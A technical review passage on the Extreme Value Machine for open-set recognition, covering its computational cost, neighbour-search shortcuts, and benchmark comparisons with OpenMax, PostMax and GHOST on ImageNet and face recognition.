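The largest EVM experiment with a reported running time is the ImageNet test by Rudd and colleagues, with 255,224 training images and 4,096 features. The EVM and Nearest Non-Outlier each finished in "a matter of hours". Rudd and colleagues projected that the kernel density classifier would take about 18 years, but they say that this implementation does not scale, so the comparison is weak evidence that the EVM is fast. They also acknowledge that Nearest Non-Outlier's method of computing class means takes noticeably less computation than fitting Weibull curves.

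Koch and colleagues give times in seconds, though on much smaller data and without naming the hardware.

| Task | Data | Conventional EVM | Their version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the last of ten batches | 2,900 photographs of 1,680 people, 128 features | 27 s | 0.7 s |
| Classifying the test set | 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, 1,024 features | 14.7 s | 2.4 s |
| Reduction, average over all batches | the same photographs of people | 3.7 times as long | – |
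| Reduction, average over all batches | CIFAR-100, 2,400 training images | 4.2 times as long | – |

They attribute the gain in the first row to partial fitting, which skips curves whose tails have not changed. That explanation is doubtful for this batch, which held about a tenth of the photographs, because the tail size was 75. If the new faces were mixed evenly among the old ones, the chance that a curve's tail contained none of them would be 0.9⁷⁵, or about 1 in 2,700, so nearly every curve would have needed a refit. Most of the saving probably came from elsewhere, perhaps from reusing old distances or keeping only one photograph per person.

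Partial fitting should help much more when the batch is small compared with the model. A new point that resembles the old ones enters about τ tails on average, however many curves the model has. Adding 100 images to the reduced ImageNet model with τ = 75 would therefore require about 7,500 refits, or 2% of the curves. The update would still need to compute 37 million distances to identify which curves to refit.

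The second row of the table compares a model of 500 extreme vectors with models of about 2,300 to 2,400. The time fell by a factor of six, slightly more than the number of vectors did. At the slower model's rate per stored vector, a query would take about 0.8 seconds with all of ImageNet stored and 0.2 seconds after reduction. Both times would be longer with 2,048 features. A GPU would be much faster, especially if it processed queries in batches, reading each stored vector only once per batch.

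The weighted cover of Koch and colleagues makes the reduction faster because it needs no bisection. For a class of N points and a tolerance of ε, bisection takes time proportional to log(1/ε)·N², compared with N² for the weighted cover. With a tolerance of 0.001, bisection could need ten rounds, so a measured speedup of about four times is plausible if it often stops early. But the classes in these tests had at most about 50 images, so the results do not show how long either method takes on a class of 1,280.

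The training times are just as hard to extrapolate. The same program would need about 3.3 hours for 1.28 million points if most of the 27 seconds was spent on Weibull fits, but 61 days if most of it was spent computing distances.

No running times for the EVM appear to have been published in 2025 or 2026, or in any year for datasets as large as current embedding collections, which can hold hundreds of millions of vectors or more. For a billion vectors with 2,048 features, the GPU that took 11 minutes for ImageNet would need about 13 years just to compute the distances.

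The closest recent measurement is for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which, like the Extreme Value Machine, must store training examples. *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer* (2026) compares methods that recognise radio transmitters by small differences in their signals. The nearest-neighbour classifier stored 78.2 MB of training features and was the slowest to answer a query. OpenMax stored 0.16 MB, about 490 times less, and took 0.4 milliseconds per query.

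### Parallel computation

EVM training is easy to spread over many processors because no curve depends on another. Rudd and colleagues point out that a program can process the classes in parallel, as well as the individual fits and distance calculations within each class. The PyPI package lets the user choose the number of parallel threads. Running in parallel shortens training time but does not reduce the total computation, and each processor needs access to the points of all the other classes. Training ends only when the slowest processor finishes, so one very large class can delay it.

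The VAST code runs the Weibull fits on a GPU, which speeds up processing "considerably", according to the description on Ecosyste.ms, which gives no figure. Bisgin and colleagues used this code but skipped the reduction to get the best accuracy, so every query required the full computation.

### Searching for neighbours

A search tree can find an anchor's tail without computing every distance. Rudd and colleagues suggest k-d trees, which divide the space into nested boxes so that the search can skip those too far away. They estimate this reduces the time per tail from N log N to τ log N. However, they warn that such trees usually require a true metric, which rules out cosine distance.

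Using vectors of length 1 avoids that restriction, because the squared Euclidean distance between two of them is exactly twice their cosine distance. Both measures rank neighbours in the same order, so a tree can search by Euclidean distance and the program can convert the results to cosine distances before the fit.

The number of features is a harder problem. A k-d tree usually saves much work only if the number of points is far larger than 2 to the power of the number of dimensions. ImageNet has 1.28 million points, or about 2²⁰, so with 2,048 features a search would visit nearly all of them, unless the features effectively occupy far fewer dimensions. A large tail size τ also removes the tree's advantage. With 64,817 points and τ = 33,998, as in the first ImageNet batch, τ log N is about half of N log N and about eight times N, the number of steps simple selection needs.

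Approximate nearest-neighbour search works better with many dimensions. It examines only the most promising part of the data, for example by following links between neighbouring points, so it will miss some neighbours. For the EVM, the effect of missing a neighbour depends on when it happens.

If the search misses a neighbour during training, it returns a more distant one instead, which widens the curve. In the five-point example, if it misses the point at distance 4 and returns one at 9, the fit changes to κ = 5.7 and λ = 3.8, and the acceptance radius at δ = 0.05 grows from 4.1 to 4.6. The effect is small with larger tails. If the search finds 95% of the neighbours, a tail of 75 extends to roughly the 79th nearest point, which is 0.3% farther away than the 75th when κ is 16.

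If the search misses an anchor at query time, the EVM can reject an input that it should accept. The search also has to return more than the nearest anchor, because a more distant one with a wider curve may have the highest Ψ. A program could retrieve a few hundred candidates and compute Ψ only for those. Nobody seems to have measured how much accuracy an EVM would lose this way.

Neither kind of search works well for very large tails, but sampling could replace both. If the tail is about a quarter of the data, the fit uses the lowest quarter of the distances. A random 1% of the other-class points, with a tail 1% as large, should then give nearly the same curve and would cut the 1.64 trillion distances to about 16 billion. Sampling would not work for a tail of 75, which would shrink to a single point.

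### Smaller batches and fewer negatives

Training in batches requires less computation if the EVM reduces the model after each batch, because new points are then compared with fewer old ones. With 20 batches of 50 ImageNet classes and a vector ratio of 0.29, the number of pairs falls from 818 billion to about 266 billion. Even smaller batches would hardly help, since the total cannot fall below 29% of the original. However, the result then depends on the order of the classes, and discarded points can no longer serve as negatives.

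Jafarzadeh and colleagues judged that retraining every class at each step was the best solution in theory, but too slow for many applications. They also rejected the fastest option, which gives each new class a curve with preset parameters, because the right boundary differs from class to class. As a compromise, they fitted curves for the new classes and accepted some forgetting of the old ones.

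*Self-Supervised Features Improve Open-World Learning* measures how much accuracy a similar shortcut loses. An EVM learned 50 ImageNet classes and then 50 more in steps. Each step added curves for the new classes without refitting the old ones. The new curves used either 20 extreme vectors from each old class as negatives or no negatives from the old classes. The table shows the average accuracy on the classes learned so far.

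| New classes per step | 20 old vectors per class | No old vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78.1% | 77.7% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 74.4% |
| 2 | 68.3% | 61.4% |
| 1 | 64.5% | not reported |

Leaving out the old classes does little harm when ten new classes arrive together, because the new classes serve as negatives for one another. When only two arrive, each has just the other to measure its margins against. A single new class has no negatives, so its Weibull models cannot be fitted.

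Using 20 vectors per class would save a lot of computation on the full ImageNet. Adding the last ten classes to a reduced model of 990 classes would take about 250 million distance calculations to old vectors instead of 4.7 billion. But this accuracy test didn't check whether curves fitted to so few negatives still reject unknown classes, because it contained none.

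## Results on deep features and the comparison with OpenMax

The EVM needs far more computation than OpenMax, which is worthwhile only if it rejects unknown inputs better. Bisgin and colleagues compared the two directly on ImageNet and found that it mostly did not.

### How OpenMax changes a network's scores

A network's last layer turns the deep features of an input into one score per class, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. OpenMax changes the logits before the softmax. To set it up, for each class, the user averages the deep features of the correctly classified training images, measures how far the class's images lie from this mean, and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances.

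For a new input, OpenMax considers the α classes with the highest logits. Let d_c be the input's distance from the mean of class c, and let F_c(d_c) be the probability under the fitted Weibull that a distance is at most d_c. OpenMax replaces the logit z_c of each of these classes and adds a logit for "unknown":

$$\hat z_c = z_c\,\bigl(1 - w_c F_c(d_c)\bigr), \qquad \hat z_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_c z_c\, w_c F_c(d_c)$$

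The weight w_c is largest for the top class and falls with rank. When an input is far from a class mean, OpenMax therefore subtracts most of the input's logit for that class and adds the subtracted amount to the "unknown" output.

Suppose three classes have logits of 10, 4 and 2, and OpenMax adjusts only the top one, with a weight of 1. The plain softmax gives the top class a probability of 0.997. If the input lies far from the class mean and F is 0.9, the top logit falls to 1 and the unknown logit is 9, so "unknown" gets a probability of 0.992. If F is 0.1, the top logit is 9 and the unknown logit is 1, so the top class gets a probability of 0.992.

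The EVM measures distances between the deep features of training points from different classes. It replaces the network's scores with the largest inclusion probability in each class and does not use the logits.

### Where each method should fail

OpenMax should have trouble with a class that contains several varieties. Suppose a class has examples around −10 and +10 on a line, so its mean is at 0, where it has no examples. An unknown input at 0 is closer to the mean than any member of the class is, so OpenMax hardly lowers the class's logit. The EVM would reject this input if other classes lay 4 to 8 units from each anchor, because its curves would then reach only about 4 units.

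The EVM should have trouble with a class that is far from all the others. In the earlier example, where the other classes were at distances of 14 to 18, it gave an input at distance 7 a 0.90 probability of belonging to the class. If the class's own members all lay within 2 units of their mean, OpenMax would move almost all of that input's logit to "unknown", wherever the other classes were.

Neither method can separate an unknown class from a known one if their features coincide. OpenMax starts from the logits, so it uses what the last layer has learned about which features distinguish the classes, while the EVM weights every feature equally. But the EVM can recognise classes that the network was never trained on, because it needs only features, whereas OpenMax needs a logit for every class.

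### Why cosine distance worked better

Rudd and colleagues explain the failure of Euclidean distance for the EVM on AlexNet features by citing an earlier finding that it works badly for comparing the deep features of individual images. They do not analyse the cause.

One probable cause is that the lengths of feature vectors vary for reasons unrelated to class. For example, if an anchor has length 10 and a second image of the same class has a vector in the same direction with length 20, their Euclidean distance is 10. An image of another class with length 10, at an angle of 50° to the anchor, is only 8.5 away, so Euclidean distance places it closer. Cosine distance gives the right order, with 0 for the image of the same class and 0.36 for the other.

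Nearest Non-Outlier behaved the opposite way, working reasonably well with Euclidean distance and failing with cosine distance. Rudd and colleagues suspect this is because the method compares images with class means instead of with one another.

A simple calculation supports their explanation for Euclidean distance. Suppose each image's vector is its class mean plus random noise with a squared length of 4, and the means of two classes are 1 apart. The average squared distance is then 8 between two images of the same class and 9 between images of different classes, so the other class is only 6% farther away. Averaging removes the noise from the class means, so an image's average squared distance is 4 from its own class mean and 5 from the other, which is 12% farther away. The failure with cosine distance may have a different cause, since Nearest Non-Outlier also learns a linear map, and a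 map learned for Euclidean distances may not suit angles.

Unknown inputs can have shorter or longer vectors than known ones, depending on the network, and cosine distance discards this length. Earlier work on small datasets found shorter vectors for unknown images. In their 2024 paper on PostMax, Cruz and colleagues found longer ones in large networks trained on ImageNet. For one class, the average length was 3.5 for true members and between 5.3 and 5.9 for images from five other collections that the network wrongly assigned to that class.

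### Recognising faces among strangers

Face recognition suits the EVM because the people to be recognised are usually not the people the network was trained on. Günther and colleagues tested the EVM in 2017 on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs of public figures. They computed 4,096 features per photograph with the VGG face network. The training set contained 602 known and 1,070 negative people, and the tests added about 4,000 people with one photograph each as the unknown classes.

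They compared three ways of scoring a new photograph:

- cosine similarity to a known person's photographs, with a threshold
- the same similarity after linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which learns a projection that brings photographs of one person together and moves different people apart
- the EVM, fitted to cosine distances, with the negative people among the other-class points

When the test included only known people, cosine similarity, LDA and the EVM did about equally well, and the best identified up to 96% of the photographs correctly. When the test added strangers who had been used as negatives in training, shown in different photographs, cosine similarity lost much of its accuracy, while LDA and the EVM did similarly well. When the strangers were entirely new, LDA became much worse at low false alarm rates, but the EVM did not. This is probably because LDA had learned to group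 the negative people into one cluster, and new strangers fall outside it. The EVM uses the negatives only to measure distances.

At a false alarm rate of 1%, the EVM identified about 60% of the photographs of known people. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with an airport camera that checks 100 passengers a minute against a list of criminals. The camera would raise one false alarm a minute and miss 40% of the criminals.

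The EVM clearly beat cosine similarity, but its lead over LDA is less certain. LDA was ahead at higher false alarm rates, and a rate of 0.1% corresponds to only about four strangers. The EVM's tail size of 500 and distance multiplier of 0.7 were also chosen on the test photographs, although most settings performed almost equally well. OpenMax was not in the comparison. Including it would have required a network with an output for each of the 602 people.

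### What the distance multiplier does

In the face study, large distance multipliers gave many strangers a probability of exactly 1. No threshold can reject such a stranger without also rejecting every known person, which made low false alarm rates impossible to reach.

This follows from the formula for Ψ, in which multiplying every scale λ by c multiplies −ln Ψ by c^(−κ). If all anchors had the same shape κ, the multiplication would change all the probabilities but not their order, and a user who sets the threshold by a false alarm rate would get the same decisions. The multiplier can therefore change results at a fixed false alarm rate in only two ways.

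The multiplier's effect depends partly on the shape parameter κ of each anchor's curve. Halving the multiplier raises −ln Ψ by a factor of 32 for an anchor with κ = 5 and by a factor of 1,024 for one with κ = 10. A small multiplier therefore reduces the influence of steep curves more than that of gradual ones.

Rounding also causes a problem. A computer working in single precision stores Ψ as exactly 1 once it is within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1. With κ = 50, this happens to every input whose distance from the anchor is less than 71% of λ, or 47% in double precision. With a multiplier of 1, λ is close to the distance of the nearest other-class points, so an input from an unknown class gets a score of exactly 1 if it is somewhat closer to the anchor than those points are. A program could avoid the problem by ranking inputs by (d/λ)^κ instead of by Ψ.

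### Three tests on ImageNet

Bisgin and colleagues ran both methods on features from ResNet-50, which they trained themselves for each experiment. They divided ImageNet classes into known, negative and unknown ones in three ways, or protocols:

| Protocol | Known classes | Negative classes | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dogs | other four-legged animals | devices, vehicles, food and the like |
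| 2 | some hunting dogs | other hunting dogs | other four-legged animals |
| 3 | a mixture of categories | the same categories | the same categories |

In protocol 1 the known classes are hard to tell apart but the unknown ones look very different from them, while in protocol 3 the known classes are easy to tell apart but the unknown ones resemble them.

They measured the correct classification rate at a fixed false positive rate. For a threshold θ, the false positive rate is the share of unknown images whose highest known-class score is at least θ. The correct classification rate is the share of known images for which the correct class has the highest score and that score is at least θ.

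The two baselines need no fitting. One uses the highest softmax probability as the score, and the other uses the highest logit. For OpenMax and the EVM, Bisgin and colleagues used validation images of known and negative classes to find the settings with the highest total correct classification rate at false positive rates of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. No unknown class influenced the choice. They also kept all of the EVM's anchors to give it the best chance.

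The table shows correct classification rates for networks trained with an ordinary softmax loss on known classes only and tested on unknown classes. A dash means that no threshold could reach that false positive rate because too many unknown images shared the highest score.

| Protocol | False positive rate | Softmax | Logit | OpenMax | EVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.142 | 0.279 | 0.041 |
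| 1 | 0.01 | 0.319 | 0.503 | 0.554 | 0.307 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.656 | 0.616 | 0.589 |
| 2 | 0.001 | – | 0.043 | 0.083 | – |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.189 | 0.280 | 0.173 | 0.189 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.440 | 0.501 | 0.416 | 0.452 |
| 3 | 0.001 | – | 0.084 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.01 | – | 0.211 | – | 0.182 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.540 | 0.519 | 0.546 | 0.524 |

OpenMax performs far better than the EVM on protocol 1, especially at low false positive rates. The difference comes from rejection, because without a threshold OpenMax labels 69% of the known images correctly and the EVM labels 67% correctly.

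On protocol 2 the EVM led OpenMax at 0.01 and 0.1, though its lead at 0.01 was only 0.016. All the scores on this protocol are multiples of 1/1,500, which suggests that there were 1,500 known test images and that this lead amounts to 24 of them. On protocol 3 OpenMax was slightly ahead at 0.1 but could not reach 0.01.

The plain logit beat the EVM in eight of the nine rows and OpenMax in five. The logit also has no settings to tune, stores no training data and adds no computation. Anyone with a network like this one would have had little reason to fit an EVM to its features.

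These results partly match the predictions from the two mechanisms. OpenMax did best where the unknown classes were far from all the known ones, and its advantage disappeared where the unknown classes were similar to known ones. But the EVM should also have done well on protocol 1. Dog breeds lie close to one another, which should keep the EVM's margins narrow, and a lorry or a pizza should fall outside them.

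### Why the EVM fell behind

Bisgin and colleagues suggest that the EVM has a harder task than OpenMax because it has to use distances between known classes to predict where unknown images will lie, while OpenMax only has to describe each class. They add that settings tuned on negative classes probably transfer badly to unknown classes, particularly on protocol 1, where the two differ most.

Their own scores give the second point some support, because the EVM did worse relative to the plain softmax on unknown classes, for which nobody had tuned it, than on negative ones. On protocol 1, at a false positive rate of 0.01, the EVM scored 0.048 higher than the softmax when the test used negative classes and 0.013 lower when it used unknown ones. At a rate of 0.1, its lead fell from 0.098 to 0.040.

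Tuning cannot be the whole explanation, though. OpenMax was tuned with the same kind of search on the same negatives, and its lead over the softmax at 0.01 grew from 0.119 to 0.235. On protocol 3, the EVM trailed the softmax at 0.1 even on the negative classes, so it had no advantage to lose.

The search also suggests that better settings would have been hard to find. With the distance multiplier at one half on protocol 1, raising the tail size from 25 to 1,000 increased the total of the four rates only from 1.44 to 1.50. This effect is much weaker than the one described by Rudd and colleagues, who attributed most of the variation in performance to the tail size. The multiplier mattered more. With a tail of 1,000, the total stayed between 1.45 and 1.51 for multipliers from 0.2 to 0.5, then fell to 1.12 at 0.9 and 0.63 at 1. At a multiplier of 1, the EVM could not reach even a false positive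 rate of 0.1, as one would expect if many negatives had scores that rounded to 1.

Another possible cause is that both methods were fitted to the same images that trained the network. Training pulls images of the same class together and pushes the classes apart, more strongly for the training images than for new ones. OpenMax's curves would then be too narrow for new images, and the EVM's margins would be too wide. The selected multipliers are consistent with this explanation. They were between 1.5 and 2.3 for OpenMax, which normally uses 1, and between 0.2 and 0.7 for the EVM, which originally used 0.5. Of the nine EVM values, six were below 0.5, two equaled it, and one was above it.

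Bisgin and colleagues propose fitting both methods to validation images instead, but have not tested this. It might help the EVM more, because the multiplier can correct the average width of its curves but not the position of its anchors. A new photograph of a dog may be farther from every training photograph of its breed than those photographs are from one another.

They also note that they could have added the negative images to the EVM's other-class points. The face study did this, and its EVM rejected new strangers well. Adding them would probably have helped most on protocol 2 and least on protocol 1, where images of four-legged animals give little help in rejecting vehicles.

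The errors on protocol 1 suggest a further cause. The area under the ROC curve, which counts all thresholds equally, was nearly the same for the EVM (0.916) and OpenMax (0.920). Yet at a false positive rate of 0.001, OpenMax recognised almost seven times as many known images. The EVM therefore ranked most unknown images correctly but gave a few of them very high scores.

Taking a maximum over many anchors could produce such errors. A hundred ImageNet classes have roughly 100,000 training images, and each one is an anchor if the set is not reduced. If each anchor had a 1 in 10 million chance of accepting a random unknown image, together they could accept up to 1% of unknown images. One mislabelled photograph, or one picture of a dog in a car, may be enough for the model to accept a car as a known class. OpenMax has only one curve per class, and a single odd image has little effect on the class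 mean. Rudd and colleagues averaged the six highest inclusion probabilities in their ImageNet test, which reduces the effect of a single anchor, whereas Bisgin and colleagues used the maximum.

No one has tested these explanations directly. Refitting the EVM on held-out images, including negatives among the other-class points, and averaging over several anchors would distinguish between them.

### Training the network to be unsure

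Bisgin and colleagues trained two further networks on each protocol, both of which also learned from the negative classes. One had an extra "garbage" output for all negative images. The other used the entropic open-set loss, which trains the network to give every known class the same probability when the input is a negative image. With 100 known classes, the target for each would be 0.01.

The next table gives the correct classification rates on unknown classes before and after the change from the softmax loss to the entropic loss.

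| Protocol | False positive rate | Softmax | Logit | OpenMax | EVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.319 → 0.408 | 0.503 → 0.496 | 0.554 → 0.586 | 0.307 → 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.550 → 0.667 | 0.656 → 0.673 | 0.616 → 0.672 | 0.589 → 0.604 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.189 → 0.231 | 0.280 → 0.266 | 0.173 → 0.265 | 0.189 → – |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.440 → 0.476 | 0.501 → 0.497 | 0.416 → 0.501 | 0.452 → 0.423 |
| 3 | 0.01 | – → 0.294 | 0.211 → 0.255 | – → 0.291 | 0.182 → – |
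| 3 | 0.1 | 0.540 → 0.568 | 0.519 → 0.558 | 0.546 → 0.574 | 0.524 → 0.548 |

OpenMax improved in every row. The EVM improved slightly in two and became much worse at a false positive rate of 0.01. Bisgin and colleagues report that the EVM did not seem to benefit from the better separation in feature space, but they do not explain why. Their description of EVM as "highly inferior" to the plain softmax on protocol 1 fits this network much better than the ordinary one, where the EVM was slightly behind the softmax at 0.01 and ahead of it at 0.1.

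Cosine distance is a plausible cause. The entropic loss encourages short feature vectors for negative and unknown images, because short vectors produce small logits and small logits produce nearly equal probabilities. The network therefore separates known from unknown images largely by vector length, which cosine distance ignores. A small change in any feature can also turn a short vector a long way, so the vectors of some unknown images will happen to point straight at an anchor, and those images will get a probability near 1.

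OpenMax also used cosine distance, but only to adjust the logits, which still depend on the length of the feature vector. Short vectors have small logits, so OpenMax benefits from the entropic loss even if the loss doesn't improve its distances. If this explanation is right, an EVM with Euclidean distance should gain from entropic training, or at least lose less, but Bisgin and colleagues tested only the cosine version.

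The garbage output did not help the EVM consistently either. On protocol 1, at a false positive rate of 0.01, the EVM's rate on unknown classes fell from 0.307 to 0.204. But on protocol 2, at a false positive rate of 0.001, it reached 0.113, the highest of any combination in the study at that setting. A threshold this strict depends on very few unknown images, so the result may be luck.

### Newer networks and simpler scores

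The scores above come from ResNet-50, a 2015 network that larger ones have since overtaken. The researchers who know OpenMax and the EVM best no longer treat them as serious competitors. In the PostMax paper, Cruz and colleagues leave both methods out of their tests, calling them "much worse" but giving no scores. Rabinowitz and colleagues also omit both from the 2025 evaluation of GHOST, citing the results of Bisgin and colleagues. Boult is an author of both papers, which makes this judgment more credible, but it is not a substitute for testing the methods on the newer networks.

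GHOST's evaluation does show the results either method would have to beat. It uses networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and takes unknown images from other collections. The table gives areas under the ROC curve for MAE-H, a large transformer network first trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. NINCO is an image collection whose makers removed every object that belongs to an ImageNet class. The "easy" and "hard" sets contain other classes from the wider ImageNet collection, and the hard ones are closer in meaning to the known classes.

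| Unknown images | Softmax | Logit | Nearest neighbours | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| NINCO | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| ImageNet, easy | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, hard | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The nearest-neighbour score is the most similar to the EVM here, because it also measures distances to individual training images. It does very well on unknown images that are unlike the known classes, but worse than the plain softmax on the hard set. An EVM might behave similarly, but its margins also depend on the other classes, so it could do better or worse.

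The softmax now beats the logit, which was usually better on ResNet-50. The lengths of the feature vectors explain at least part of this reversal. Apart from any constant term, a logit is the product of the feature vector's length, the length of the class's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In these networks, unknown images tend to have longer feature vectors, which inflates their logits. PostMax removes this effect by dividing the highest logit by the feature vector's length, which leaves a score based on the angle, like cosine distance.

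GHOST also corrects the highest logit. For each feature, it measures how many standard deviations the input lies from the predicted class's mean, then divides the logit by the sum of these deviations. Like OpenMax, both newer methods adjust the network's own scores, and GHOST also uses the input's distance from a class mean. Unlike the EVM, neither measures distances between classes.

The improvement over the simple baselines varies with the test set and the network. Cruz and colleagues chose each method's threshold on one set of unknown images and then counted correct decisions on others, including correct rejections. On the Hiera-H transformer, PostMax was right on 86.4% of images in the test with OpenImage-O, and the plain softmax on 81.4%. On NINCO the figures were 74.0% and 73.9%. When they chose the threshold on the easy ImageNet set and tested on the hard one, PostMax was right on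 63.4% and the softmax on 67.3%. GHOST's advantage also mostly disappeared on DenseNet-121, the least accurate of the four networks Rabinowitz and colleagues tried it on.

Distance-based scores also depend more on the choice of network than scores from a trained output layer do. When Bhatti and colleagues tested ResNet-50, nearest-neighbour distances were hardly better than guessing, but a score computed from the logits had an area under the ROC curve of 0.65. With CLIP, the two scores performed almost equally well. The ResNet-50 in that test had not been trained on the known classes, unlike the one that Bisgin and colleagues used, so both OpenMax's distances and the EVM's could fail completely on features from such a network.

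Even the best of these methods accepts many unknown images. When the threshold is set to keep 95% of its accuracy on known classes, MAE-H accepts 51% of the images in NINCO with plain softmax and 35% with GHOST.
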